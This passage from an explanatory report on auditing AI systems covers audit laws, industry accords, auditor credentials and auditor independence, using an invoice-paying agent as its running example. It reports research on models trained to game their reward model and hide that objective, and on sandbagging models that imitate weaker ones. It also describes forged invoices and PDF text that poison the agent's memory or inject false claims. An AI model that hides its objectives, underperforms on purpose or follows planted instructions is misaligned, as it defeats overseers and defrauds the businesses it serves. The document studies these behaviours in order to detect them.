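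Companies may still want such an audit in case someone sues them. If the invoice agent caused a loss and the vendor had undergone an audit to a standard identified under SB 813, a court could treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an early draft would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified. Immunity would have been a stronger reason to seek an audit, but it would also have rewarded companies for finding a lenient certifier. Legislators dropped that provision, along with one in another draft, analysed by the California State Assembly, that gave a state commission a role in setting audit standards.

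### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

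Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company runs controls during training and deployment, including some meant to stop its models from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks those controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The hacking clause followed a series of incidents in which misconfigured tests and other failures let models reach real organisations.

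The outside assessor examines whether the controls "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This covers how the controls operate, but not how they were designed. For example, an auditor could confirm that an alert triggers when a model scans more than 1,000 outside computers without considering whether 1,000 is far too high.

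The four commitments do not specify how often the assessor must report, and none requires publication. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. For now, Trump calls the accord morally binding and wants AI companies to police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

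The accord therefore gives outsiders little to enforce, but it may still have some effect. A signatory that hires no outside reviewer will find that hard to explain to customers, and a board committee that receives a critical report can no longer claim ignorance. Because the text allows an "auditor or evaluator", an accounting firm or a specialist such as METR could fill the role, though their reports would probably be very different.

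Two of the signatories had already separately pledged to use embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to this in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for a period, rather than only visiting once a year to request documents. They could notice, for example, that a team had skipped a safety test to meet a release date, which might never appear in the records an annual auditor sees. But someone who works beside the developer's staff every day may become reluctant to criticise them. The pledges will be more useful if the terms state who pays the evaluators, what they may publish, and whether the developer can remove them after a bad report.

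### Outside assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" for high-risk systems, but providers of most systems on its list of high-risk uses, such as tools for hiring or university admissions, do the assessment themselves. An outside organisation (a "notified body") must assess certain biometric systems when the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require an outside assessor. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

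A separate part of the Act covers frontier models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers follow it. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for large-scale risks. They may skip this if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception shows that the code's drafters expected evaluators to be scarce.

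### How an audit of a frontier developer would work

None of these texts explains in detail how an auditor should examine a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues propose a method in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is the fullest public account of what such an audit could involve. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, so they might benefit from a larger market for audits.

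Its audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, how it makes safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. A developer could test its public chatbot carefully while giving an untested internal model access to the company's code, and an audit limited to the chatbot would miss this.

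An audit begins with an agreement on its scope and on how much confidence it should provide. The auditors then obtain confidential evidence and choose their own tests, and they need not accept the company's preferred measures. The company may correct factual errors in the draft but may not influence the conclusions. The public can read a summary or redacted version of the final report, while the full version goes to the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators. Auditors periodically conduct a thorough review of slow-moving matters such as governance. New releases and serious incidents trigger extra reviews, and software monitors anything that changes daily.

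Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's results. AAL-1 corresponds to current best practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on the company's statements and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks.

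The two highest levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. This would require proof, for example, that customers use the same model the auditors tested and that the company has no undisclosed model elsewhere. Documents can't prove either, because a dishonest company could leave any such model out of its records.

Auditors need more access to provide a higher level of assurance. The relevant evidence includes the model's internal workings, its training process, records of the company's computing use, minutes of safety decisions and staff interviews. For example, if a developer claims that no single employee can copy an unreleased model, auditors working at a low level might read the access policy and see a demonstration. At a higher level, they could rely less on the company by interviewing engineers separately, comparing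 the policy with server logs and having a tester try to copy a harmless file protected in the same way.

The Illinois law does not refer to assurance levels or anything similar. Two developers could each publish a favourable report, one based mainly on documents and the other on weeks of independent testing. The law requires the auditor to describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so a careful reader may notice the difference, unless the developer has redacted those details.

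An audit of the invoice vendor is much smaller. The auditors need the agent's code, settings and logs, but not the model's training records, which the vendor couldn't supply. They can also see most of the possible harm in bank records, whereas an auditor of a frontier developer has to assess disasters that have never happened. Some laws cover companies that use AI tools made by others, such as New York City's audit rule for hiring tools.

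### Whether one kind of firm could do the work

An accounting firm could probably do much of the Illinois audit. It could check whether the developer published each required document, whether managers approved each release and whether the company followed its own procedures. Accountants will also know the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards". But if the framework requires a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the accountants would need experts to judge whether the test was any good.

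Security testers could try to steal a model or switch off its monitoring, and they could recognise a badly isolated test environment. Their normal work gives them less practice in judging whether a board committee had enough information to approve a release.

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would be better able to judge tests for dangerous capabilities. They might have more trouble with formal audit work, such as tracing each conclusion to its evidence and checking that a company's records are complete. They may also be too small to examine several large developers at once, and the Illinois duty begins on the same day for every developer that already qualifies.

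Joint teams are therefore the most realistic way to audit frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise. Both states allow this. California requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills collectively, and the Illinois General Assembly counts experience of contracting experts towards an auditor's competence. But a lead auditor in Illinois must sign for the whole result. An accountant who leads an audit will be certifying conclusions about hacking and biology that rest largely on other people's judgement, so those people's credentials are important.

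For the invoice vendor, an accountant and a security tester who has attacked AI agents before would usually be enough.

### Cost, secrecy and unsettled criteria

Companies objected to the Californian bills partly because of cost. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis of AB 1405 records the concern that audits are expensive and the field is still developing. An analysis for the California Legislature estimated that running the 2025 version of the registry would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Under the final law, auditors' fees pay for the registry. If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A Big Four firm could easily afford that, but it might put a small testing company out of business.

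Legislators responded mostly by limiting who has to pay. Illinois exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the audit, and California does not require any company to buy one. SB 813 also tells the state to accept existing audit reports where practicable, so that companies don't pay twice for similar work. These provisions address much of the objection for small companies but less of it for small auditors, who would still have to pay the registration fee.

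Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer's safety tests may reveal how to misuse its model, and a leaked file could help a competitor or a foreign government. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers under controlled terms. They propose letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Another proposal is to have AI analyse or summarise records the company won't share directly. Its output would need checking, since a summary written by the developer's own model could omit the problem the auditors were looking for.

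Restrictions on note-taking also make an audit harder to verify. Auditors normally keep enough evidence for an experienced colleague to see how they reached a conclusion. If a developer in Illinois prevents them from copying anything, they may be unable to prove that a safety test failed when the developer disagrees. One solution is to keep the auditors' working papers in a locked room at the developer's office and let the auditors control access to them.

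Supporters have answered the objection about the lack of settled criteria least well. At a hearing on AB 1405 in July 2025, the Chamber of Commerce objected that standards were lacking, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary. The Business Software Alliance (2025), which represents software companies, also opposed the bill that August. The final version requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

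California's working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help identify standards. The state must publish its criteria for designated auditors by 1 January 2028, the day the audit duty begins in Illinois. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have little or no time to learn from those criteria, and will at first have to rely on each developer's own framework and their own professional judgement.

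Brundage and colleagues expect standards to improve as auditors learn what works. Waiting for complete standards would delay that learning, so it seems reasonable to start by auditing whether developers keep their own promises.

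## Whether auditors are trained to recognise AI failures

Most people who sell AI assurance learned their trade by auditing accounts, certifying management systems or testing network security. Several organisations now offer credentials in AI auditing, but those for auditors mostly test knowledge of governance and standards, and the practical examinations are for security testers. No published study appears to have measured how often accounting auditors find faults planted in an AI system, so the evidence about their skills is indirect.

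### What an AI auditor has to be able to do

An auditor first has to understand how the system works. Suppose the invoice agent keeps notes on each supplier's habits between jobs. On Monday a forged invoice leads it to note that a certain bank account belongs to a long-standing supplier. On Thursday a genuine bill arrives from that supplier without bank details, and the agent takes the account from its notes. An accountant who traces Thursday's payment will find a genuine bill, a matching purchase order and a wrong account number. If the accountant doesn't know that the agent keeps notes, they may assume the wrong number is a typing error.

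The auditor then has to choose tests. Penetration testers look for ways to misuse a system, so they can miss failures that happen without an attacker. For example, if the agent reads a €600 credit note as a bill, it pays €600 to a supplier that owes the buyer €600, and the buyer is €1,200 worse off. An accountant would think to test credit notes, but might send only clean ones and not a poor scan in which the minus sign has disappeared.

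Test results that vary between runs are easy to misinterpret. If an AI agent approves a duplicate invoice in one run and rejects it in the next, an auditor used to conventional software may dismiss the approval as a glitch instead of repeating the test more times and reporting how often the agent approves the invoice.

Some familiar controls don't work on AI. Accountants trust a payment more when a second person has reviewed it, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake. If one AI agent prepares a payment and another reviews it, an accountant might still record an independent review. But if both agents use the same underlying model, a sentence that fools one may well fool the other. Security testers can also trust a familiar defence too much. Many attacks on databases use special characters, which developers can remove or neutralise. That defence doesn't stop a PDF stating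 that "this account has already been verified", because the attack is an ordinary sentence.

Finally, an auditor has to know when to call a specialist. The vendor might report that its agent read 99% of 5,000 test invoices correctly. An accountant can confirm the percentage by recounting the errors. A machine-learning specialist would also ask whether the vendor had trained the agent on those same invoices, because it may then do much worse on new ones. An auditor unaware of this problem has no reason to call the specialist.

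### What the credentials require

ISACA, an association of IT auditors, offers the Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential and lists its syllabus in *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*. PECB, which certifies individuals, offers an ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor credential, described in its *Candidate Handbook ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor*. Two training companies, Global Knowledge in *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification* and Digicomp in *PECB Certified ISO/IEC 42001 Auditor*, give the formats of these multiple-choice exams. The security training company OffSec runs a practical exam in AI red teaming. ISO (2025) sets competence rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 42006.

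| Credential or rule | What it checks | How | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA's AAIA | Knowledge | 90 multiple-choice questions in 2.5 hours | A passing score |
| PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 auditor exam | Knowledge | 80 multiple-choice questions in three hours, open book | 70% correct, plus experience for the lead auditor credential |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Education, experience and knowledge | The certification body assesses its own auditors | Four years in IT or data protection, one year related to AI, 24 hours of audit training |
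| OffSec AI Red Teamer | Practical skill | A 24-hour attack on a simulated company, then a written report | 75 points out of 100 |

Of the knowledge tests, ISACA's exam comes closest to covering AI failures. Its largest part, AI operations, makes up 46% of the exam and includes testing techniques, supervision of AI outputs, and threats specific to AI. If ISACA spreads the questions in that part evenly over its seven topics, about 12 of the exam's 90 questions cover testing techniques or AI-specific threats. The official preparation course takes about 11 hours.

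ISACA also publishes 23 tasks that a candidate should be able to do, and 21 of them begin with "evaluate". One is to evaluate an organisation's programme for managing threats and vulnerabilities in AI. A good auditor could do this for the invoice vendor by checking that the programme has an owner, a list of threats and a record of repairs, without being able to recognise an instruction planted in a PDF. The syllabus also covers using AI in an audit, which is a different skill from auditing AI.

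Candidates for ISACA's AI audit credential probably have at least some auditing experience. At launch, only people with an active credential as an IT auditor, internal auditor or certified public accountant could apply, according to Accounting Today's *ISACA offers AI audit credential*. ISACA has since changed the entry rules.

PECB's lead auditor syllabus has less about AI. One of its seven domains covers AI, another covers the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, and the other five cover auditing. For the AI domain, candidates are expected to distinguish machine learning, deep learning and neural networks and to explain an AI system's life cycle. The domain also includes "soft computing" and "semantic computing", but it doesn't list hallucinations or prompt injection. NobleProg, a training company, outlines a five-day course with the first day on AI management systems and the standard, the next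 three on the audit, and the last for the exam. Candidates may take the exam without attending a course.

This may be a reasonable balance for someone who will audit risk assessments and management reviews. But a buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" on a business card may assume that the person can test an agent. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Practitioner* (2024) describes a longer, three-step qualification that includes a module called "Practical Application". The qualification is meant to prepare people to lead and manage audits, so the module probably gives practice in auditing management systems.

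### The competence rules for certification bodies

Certification bodies must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 work, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), so the standard matters more than any single course. Besides meeting the conditions in the table, each auditor needs university-level education or training and must have completed at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems in the past five years. Those audits can be of quality or information security management. A data protection officer who spent a year writing a company's AI policy could probably meet the work experience conditions without ever testing a model.

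ISO sets many of the technical requirements for the team as a whole. Every member must know the basic concepts of AI and the stages of an AI system's life, but knowledge of algorithms, machine learning, bias, data quality and information security only has to exist somewhere in the team. This is sensible because few people know all these subjects well, but it means a team of three may depend on one person for everything technical. The invoice vendor should ask who that person is and how many days they will spend on the audit.

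The rules deal well with one of the skills above, knowing when the evidence is inadequate. Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do an adequate audit without that material, they must tell the client that the audit can't take place until they have access to it.

ISO's requirements for audit teams cover finding faults in much less detail. The team must be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the client's management system. For example, if the invoice agent wrongly accused a small supplier of fraud and the supplier lost its bank account, the team should be able to find the risk assessment that omitted this risk. But the team starts from an incident somebody has already noticed. ISO does not require any auditor to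 have attacked an AI system or measured its error rate.

Until the end of 2027, two years after the year the rules were published, team leaders can also substitute three audits against the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 for the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits normally required. ISO had little choice, since hardly anyone had audited AI management systems when it wrote the rules. But a vendor certified in 2026 may have had a lead auditor whose experience was mostly in information security.

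India's accreditation board for certification bodies, NABCB, has turned these rules into a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The certification body lists which of its documents covers each requirement, and NABCB's assessors mark each entry as compliant or not. The checklist can show that a certification body has no criteria for its auditors' AI knowledge, but not whether the auditors have that knowledge. An accreditor can judge that better by watching them work, as AIUC did with Sensiba.

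### The practical examination

OffSec's exam requires candidates to break into a simulated company network that uses AI. Eight of its ten machines carry points. A machine with an AI weakness is worth 15 points and one with a conventional weakness is worth ten. The scoring implies that five of the eight have AI weaknesses, worth 75 points in total. A candidate who scores nothing on two of those five can reach only 70 points and fails, however good their conventional hacking is.

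The candidate then has 24 hours to write a report that a competent reader could follow to repeat every attack. OffSec deducts points for missing steps, even if the attack worked. Candidates may use any tool or reference, and OffSec encourages them to use AI throughout. OffSec says one of its employees supervises the exam. The accompanying course is aimed at experienced security professionals.

Someone who passes has therefore found and exploited real weaknesses in AI systems, which no multiple-choice exam can establish. But the exam tests attacking, and an auditor needs other skills too. A candidate gets the points after one successful attack and doesn't have to find out whether it works every time or once in 50 attempts. Two machines have no deliberate weaknesses, but candidates earn nothing for correctly reporting that they are sound. An auditor who finds no fault in the invoice agent has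 to explain how strong that evidence is, and OffSec does not score this skill.

The best candidate to test the invoice agent would probably hold a practical credential and work with an accountant who understands payments. Auditors will list their certifications in California's future registry without any endorsement from the state, so clients will need to read those credentials carefully.

### What surveys and job advertisements reveal

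The largest body of evidence on the accounting firms' skills is a Financial Times analysis of more than 50,000 Big Four job advertisements, reported in The Irish Times' *Big Four firms post more job ads for AI specialists than auditors*. In 2025, jobs with AI skills as a core requirement made up almost 7% of the firms' advertisements, up from less than 2% in 2022. Audit jobs made up just under 3%. About four-fifths of the AI jobs required coding.

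The advertisements came from six English-speaking countries and ran from January 2020 to January 2026. The newspaper used a language model to classify them and checked a random sample of 500 by hand. It left out graduate and intern posts, which may lower the audit share considerably because accounting firms recruit many auditors straight from university. One of the firms also pointed out that a single advertisement can cover several vacancies, and that some people get their jobs through recruiters or retraining.

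The classification also makes it hard to count the people who might audit AI. The newspaper defined audit as assurance over financial statements and excluded IT and cyber security audits, where a firm would probably place someone who examines AI controls. Some advertisements asked for both audit and AI experience, but most of those were for product managers and developers who build AI tools for auditors. Others were for people to sell AI to clients or help colleagues use it. The firms are hiring people who understand AI, but the figures don't show that these people perform AI assurance.

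A Gartner survey of audit leaders in August 2026 found that 93% used AI in some way in their own work and 38% had an AI strategy, according to ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, which does not give the number of people surveyed. Most used it for research, planning, drafting reports and suggesting risks, while only 30% used it for audit testing or to write code for audits. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft reports will have seen it invent a fact, which is useful experience, but they may never have seen an agent take a wrong action through a tool.

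The UK government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance lists skills among the main obstacles to a larger market, along with quality, access to information and innovation. The government planned for a consortium to develop a skills and competencies framework. This is evidence that officials and companies in the field perceive a skills shortage, but the roadmap did not involve testing any auditors.

In 2025 the FRC found a related weakness when it reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools, including AI, for use in financial audits. The firms generally did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. They had procedures for checking a tool before auditors used it, but much less evidence of how it performed afterwards. A firm assessing the invoice vendor's monitoring would expect the vendor to have that evidence.

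The Irish Times reported that 23% of audit committee chairs, who oversee a company's auditors, had "limited" confidence in AI. The figure comes from a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a research group for large audit firms. One of the chairs' worries was that auditors would come to rely on AI and become less sceptical. That would be a particular problem in AI assurance, where clients pay auditors mainly to be sceptical of an AI system's answers.

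### Experiments that test detection directly

Researchers have measured detection by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to aim for high scores from the system that rated its answers, even where the ratings were wrong. For example, the model learned that recipes with chocolate scored higher, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

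Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without being told its hidden objective. Three could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. The successful teams combined methods including searches of the training data, attacks on the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to interpret.

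Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, the 95% exact confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The effect of access is also uncertain, because if one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least. The exercise used only a model with a hidden objective, so it couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly flag a harmless model.

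Even so, the result should worry an auditor who has only an outsider's access. The participants were AI researchers who had days to study a single model, and the team that could only send prompts found nothing. The invoice vendor's auditor has similarly limited access to the underlying model, because the frontier developer does not share the model's internal workings or training data.

A later exercise involving the UK AI Security Institute did include harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately performed badly under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify these. Some imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat tests based only on their answers. Training a model briefly on a correct example worked best, because it brought back the hidden ability. But it sometimes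 improved the harmless models too, so it could produce false positives.

AI agents can also do the searching. Anthropic built one to investigate the model with the hidden objective, and reported in July 2025 that it succeeded in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many separate investigations raised the success rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some tools that worked well when tested alone did not help an agent that had to decide when to use them and what the results meant. Human auditors may have the same problem if their firm gives them such tools with only brief training.

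None of these participants was an accounting auditor, and a hidden objective is much harder to find than a missing payment limit, so a buyer can't use these results to predict how a Big Four team would do on the invoice agent. An accounting firm could find out by planting faults in copies of such an agent, mixing in some sound copies, and having different kinds of team examine them. If accountants working alone found 50% of the faults and mixed teams found 80%, about 40 independent searches by each kind of team would usually be enough to detect the difference. A firm with tens of thousands of auditors could run this as part of its training.

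### The Deloitte and KPMG cases

In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that don't exist. The Associated Press reported that the contract was worth A$440,000, or about US$290,000. Deloitte had reviewed the computer system and rules that the government used to automatically penalise welfare recipients who failed to meet their obligations. A corrected version of the report disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model. The firm did not publicly confirm that the model had caused the errors, and the government said the report's recommendations had not changed.

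The case is close to AI assurance, because Deloitte was reviewing an automated system that made decisions about people. But preventing the failure required no special knowledge of AI. Auditors learn early to check claims against their sources, and looking up each cited paper would have exposed the invented ones. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed the problem when he saw a book attributed to a colleague on a subject outside her field. Deloitte's reviewers apparently lacked either that knowledge or the time to check, and training in neural networks would not have provided either.

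Deloitte's bad report undermines the assumption that review by experienced people is enough to catch an AI failure. Fluent text with complete footnotes looks like careful research, so a reviewer may check the argument without checking the footnotes. One report cannot establish how often Deloitte makes such errors.

KPMG's pilot, which used AI agents to audit a FTSE 250 company, was better designed to learn about such errors. The firm built the agents in four months and relied only on the conventional audit when it signed the accounts. Its staff set the agents' objectives, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. The Irish Times reports that Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, told the Financial Times that the agents sometimes went deeper than the human team and asked better questions. In one area a person had to step in because an agent failed to match a set of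 regulations to the company's documents.

This intervention is evidence that KPMG's staff could recognise at least one AI failure in a field they knew well. The team included people who had built the agents, and it had a conventional audit for comparison. An auditor examining a client's AI for the first time has neither advantage. KPMG has not published how many errors the agents made or how many the staff found, so the single reported correction could mean that the agents were very reliable or that reviewers missed most of their mistakes.

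KPMG says its system records the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, which would let another team review the same work and count the errors. The firm plans to extend the project to as many as 20 larger audits. In these audits, it could insert false regulations and altered invoices into the test data and record how many the agents miss and how many of those the staff catch.

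Mark Babington of the FRC said auditors must be able to explain how they used AI, "challenge its outputs and stand behind the evidence". Both cases concern auditors' own use of AI, but they matter for AI assurance because a firm that can't reliably catch errors in AI it chose and configured itself is unlikely to do better with a client's AI.

### How the firms are responding

EY has announced the largest training programme. It plans to train all its audit and technology risk staff during 2026, partly in person, and to update the content as rules and technology change, according to The Paypers. Alongside the programme, EY is adding AI agents to the software that its 130,000 assurance staff use for financial audits, so much of the training presumably covers how to use those agents. That should help staff understand AI systems and notice when results vary. EY has not published what staff must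 be able to do after the training, so a client can't tell whether it covers attacking an agent or recognising a control that doesn't work on AI.

EY is also turning some of its auditors into AI developers, according to *EY leverages AI for audit* (Cohn, 2026). Building an AI agent is a good way to learn its weaknesses, because the builder soon sees it ignore an instruction or invent a result. But developers mostly practise making a system work, and auditors also need practice in finding inputs, such as an unusual invoice, that make someone else's system fail.

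EY uses the title "forward deployed engineer" for two different jobs, which a buyer could easily confuse. In the UK and Ireland, EY (2026) is recruiting senior engineers for consulting work, in which they design, build and run AI systems for clients. On 19 November 2026, EY's American firm announced engineers within its assurance practice, in what it calls a new specialised role that combines assurance fundamentals with advanced AI and engineering skills. The American engineers could fill a gap if they test clients' AI systems. They could equally spend their time on EY's own audit software, so a client that wants its agent tested should ask for the engineers to be named in the contract.

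Mixed teams are the most convincing response, because they don't require every accountant to become an engineer. EY (2024) planned to move about 9,000 technology risk specialists into its assurance business, and PwC also uses mixed teams. An accountant and an engineer could together cover most of what an audit of the invoice agent requires, since the engineer would know that the agent has a memory and the accountant would know what a credit note should look like.

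A mixed team can still miss a failure if the specialist arrives too late. For example, the accountant might write the audit plan, record the second AI agent as an independent reviewer and ask the engineer to check only the login system. If the engineer had seen the whole plan, they would have spotted immediately that the two agents share a model. It is better to have the specialist help write the plan and comment on every control that involves AI. The partner who signs the report also has to understand the specialist's findings well enough to question them, and broad training such as EY's is most useful for this.

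Finding the specialists may be the greater problem. PwC's global chair, Mohamed Kande, said in 2025 that the firm wanted "hundreds and hundreds" of AI engineers and could not find them, according to The Irish Times. Audit firms compete with technology companies for these engineers, and their own consulting and software teams want them too. If a firm earns more from building systems for some clients than from testing the systems of others, it will be tempted to leave its assurance teams short of engineers.

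## Independence, incentives and the record of AI audits

A skilled audit team can still give a buyer a misleading report on the invoice agent. The vendor usually chooses and pays the auditors, decides what they may examine and controls who reads the report. Each of these powers can weaken an audit even if everyone involved is honest.

### What the client controls

Suppose an auditor earns €40,000 a year from the invoice vendor and hopes to keep the job for five years. A critical report in the first year could cost it €160,000 in later fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The vendor would never reach that share at a large accounting firm, though the partner in charge might still depend on it for a bonus. A small firm that tests only frontier models could easily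 get more than that from one developer, because there are few developers to work for. It also needs the developers' permission to test their next models, so it has a reason to soften its criticism even if a charity pays its costs.

The vendor can also shop for a lenient auditor. It might ask three firms whether approving 50 payments with one click counts as 50 approvals, and hire the firm that says yes. Or it can hire a strict firm and exclude scanned invoices from the audit because the agent often misreads them. An honest report would disclose the exclusion, but a buyer who reads only the conclusion would miss it.

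Control over publication may matter most. If a weak agent has a 30% chance of passing any one firm's test and the vendor hires three firms, the vendor has about a 66% chance of getting at least one favourable report, assuming the results are independent. The vendor can show buyers that report and keep the others confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators of frontier models usually work under confidential contracts, and that outsiders sometimes don't learn who the evaluators are. This secrecy prevents outsiders from counting the unpublished reports.

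These pressures are weaker when the client wants to know the truth. A vendor that hires penetration testers to find flaws before fraudsters do gains nothing from a lenient test. But when the vendor wants a document to show customers, a long list of flaws makes its product harder to sell.

### Designing controls and then judging them

In January, the invoice vendor pays an accounting firm to design its payment controls. The firm recommends that a clerk approve every payment over €1,000. In September, the vendor asks the same firm for an assurance report on those controls. A good auditor would ask whether the limit is too high, since a fraudster could send 20 invoices for €900 each and collect €18,000 without a clerk seeing any of them. But the firm chose the limit, and if it criticises it, the vendor may want a refund for the earlier advice. The firm may also miss the problem, because it has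 already decided that €1,000 is reasonable.

ISAE 3000 requires the firm to follow the international ethics code for accountants or rules at least as demanding. The code gives almost exactly this situation, designing IT controls and then reporting on them, as an example of a self-review threat. The firm must remove the threat, reduce it to an acceptable level or decline the work, and it may never take over management's decisions about the subject. A common safeguard is to use a different team for the assurance. That team may notice what the designers missed, but the finding would still embarrass its own firm.

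In Britain, the FRC's Ethical Standard makes management responsible for designing, implementing and maintaining internal control, and for deciding which of the firm's recommendations to carry out. Under the standard, the threat is greater when managers have no alternative to the firm's own recommendation. If the firm offered the vendor only the €1,000 limit, and nobody at the vendor knew enough to question it, the firm in effect made the decision.

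According to the FRC's *Audit and Ethical Guidance*, auditors and assurance practitioners must consider how the arrangement would look to an objective, reasonable and informed third party. The standard applies to financial audits and other assurance engagements in the public interest, so ordinary work for a private software vendor may fall under the code of the accountant's professional body instead. Under a similar rule, American accountants may advise on controls if the client's managers oversee the work and make the decisions, but they lose their independence if they accept responsibility for the controls.

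The firm should therefore refuse to assure the approval rule. It could offer to check only whether clerks approved every payment over €1,000, but a buyer would probably take a favourable report as evidence that the limit itself is sound. The vendor would do better to hire a second firm, which could read the first firm's design notes and ask why it chose €1,000.

Certification bodies have a stricter rule. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, prohibits them from selling any consulting on management systems. A body that certifies a vendor against ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't also have designed the vendor's AI management system.

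No comparable rule binds penetration testers as a profession. Some belong to CREST, an industry body with a code of conduct, and others accept limits in their contracts, but neither is required, and testers need no licence. A testing firm may recommend a guardrail, install it and then report that it blocks the original attack. Even an ordinary retest involves a little self-review, because the testers are checking a repair they proposed. This does little harm when the vendor only wants the repair to work, but a buyer who relies on the retest should ask who designed the repair. From 2029, California will forbid this kind of self-review, but only in the audits its new law covers.

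### What the FRC's November 2026 guidance covers

On 16 November 2026, the FRC published guidance for financial auditors who share insights from AI and other technology with the companies they audit. The guidance covers auditors' own use of AI, not assurance over a client's AI, and adds no requirements. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026) reports that auditors had asked for help applying the existing Ethical Standard, often in situations involving technology.

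The FRC's guidance covers auditors who share AI-derived insights with a company's managers or board, and auditors who give them access to the technology to produce insights themselves. According to *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026), the guidance describes four threats to independence: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity. These threats arise when the work behind an insight is not part of the financial audit.

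Suppose the invoice buyer's financial auditor runs an AI tool over the buyer's payments and finds that clerks never approved 12 of them. If the missing approvals point to a significant weakness in the buyer's controls, auditing standards require the auditor to tell the board. The FRC does not treat such a report as a separate service or a threat to independence. The same tool might show that the buyer could save money by changing its delivery company. That advice has nothing to do with the accounts, and an auditor who regularly offers it may look too close to management.

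Proprietary technology can add a self-interest threat. If the buyer has no similar tool, outsiders may suspect that the auditor is demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work", a phrase Wraight quotes from the guidance. If the auditor's insights lead it to help run the company, it faces a management threat. The FRC does not expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight, and says that insights from work supporting the audit opinion may often need no formal review.

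The Irish Times reported the FRC's warning that AI could pose a "distinct threat" to auditors' integrity and independence when they use insights from AI agents to advise their clients.

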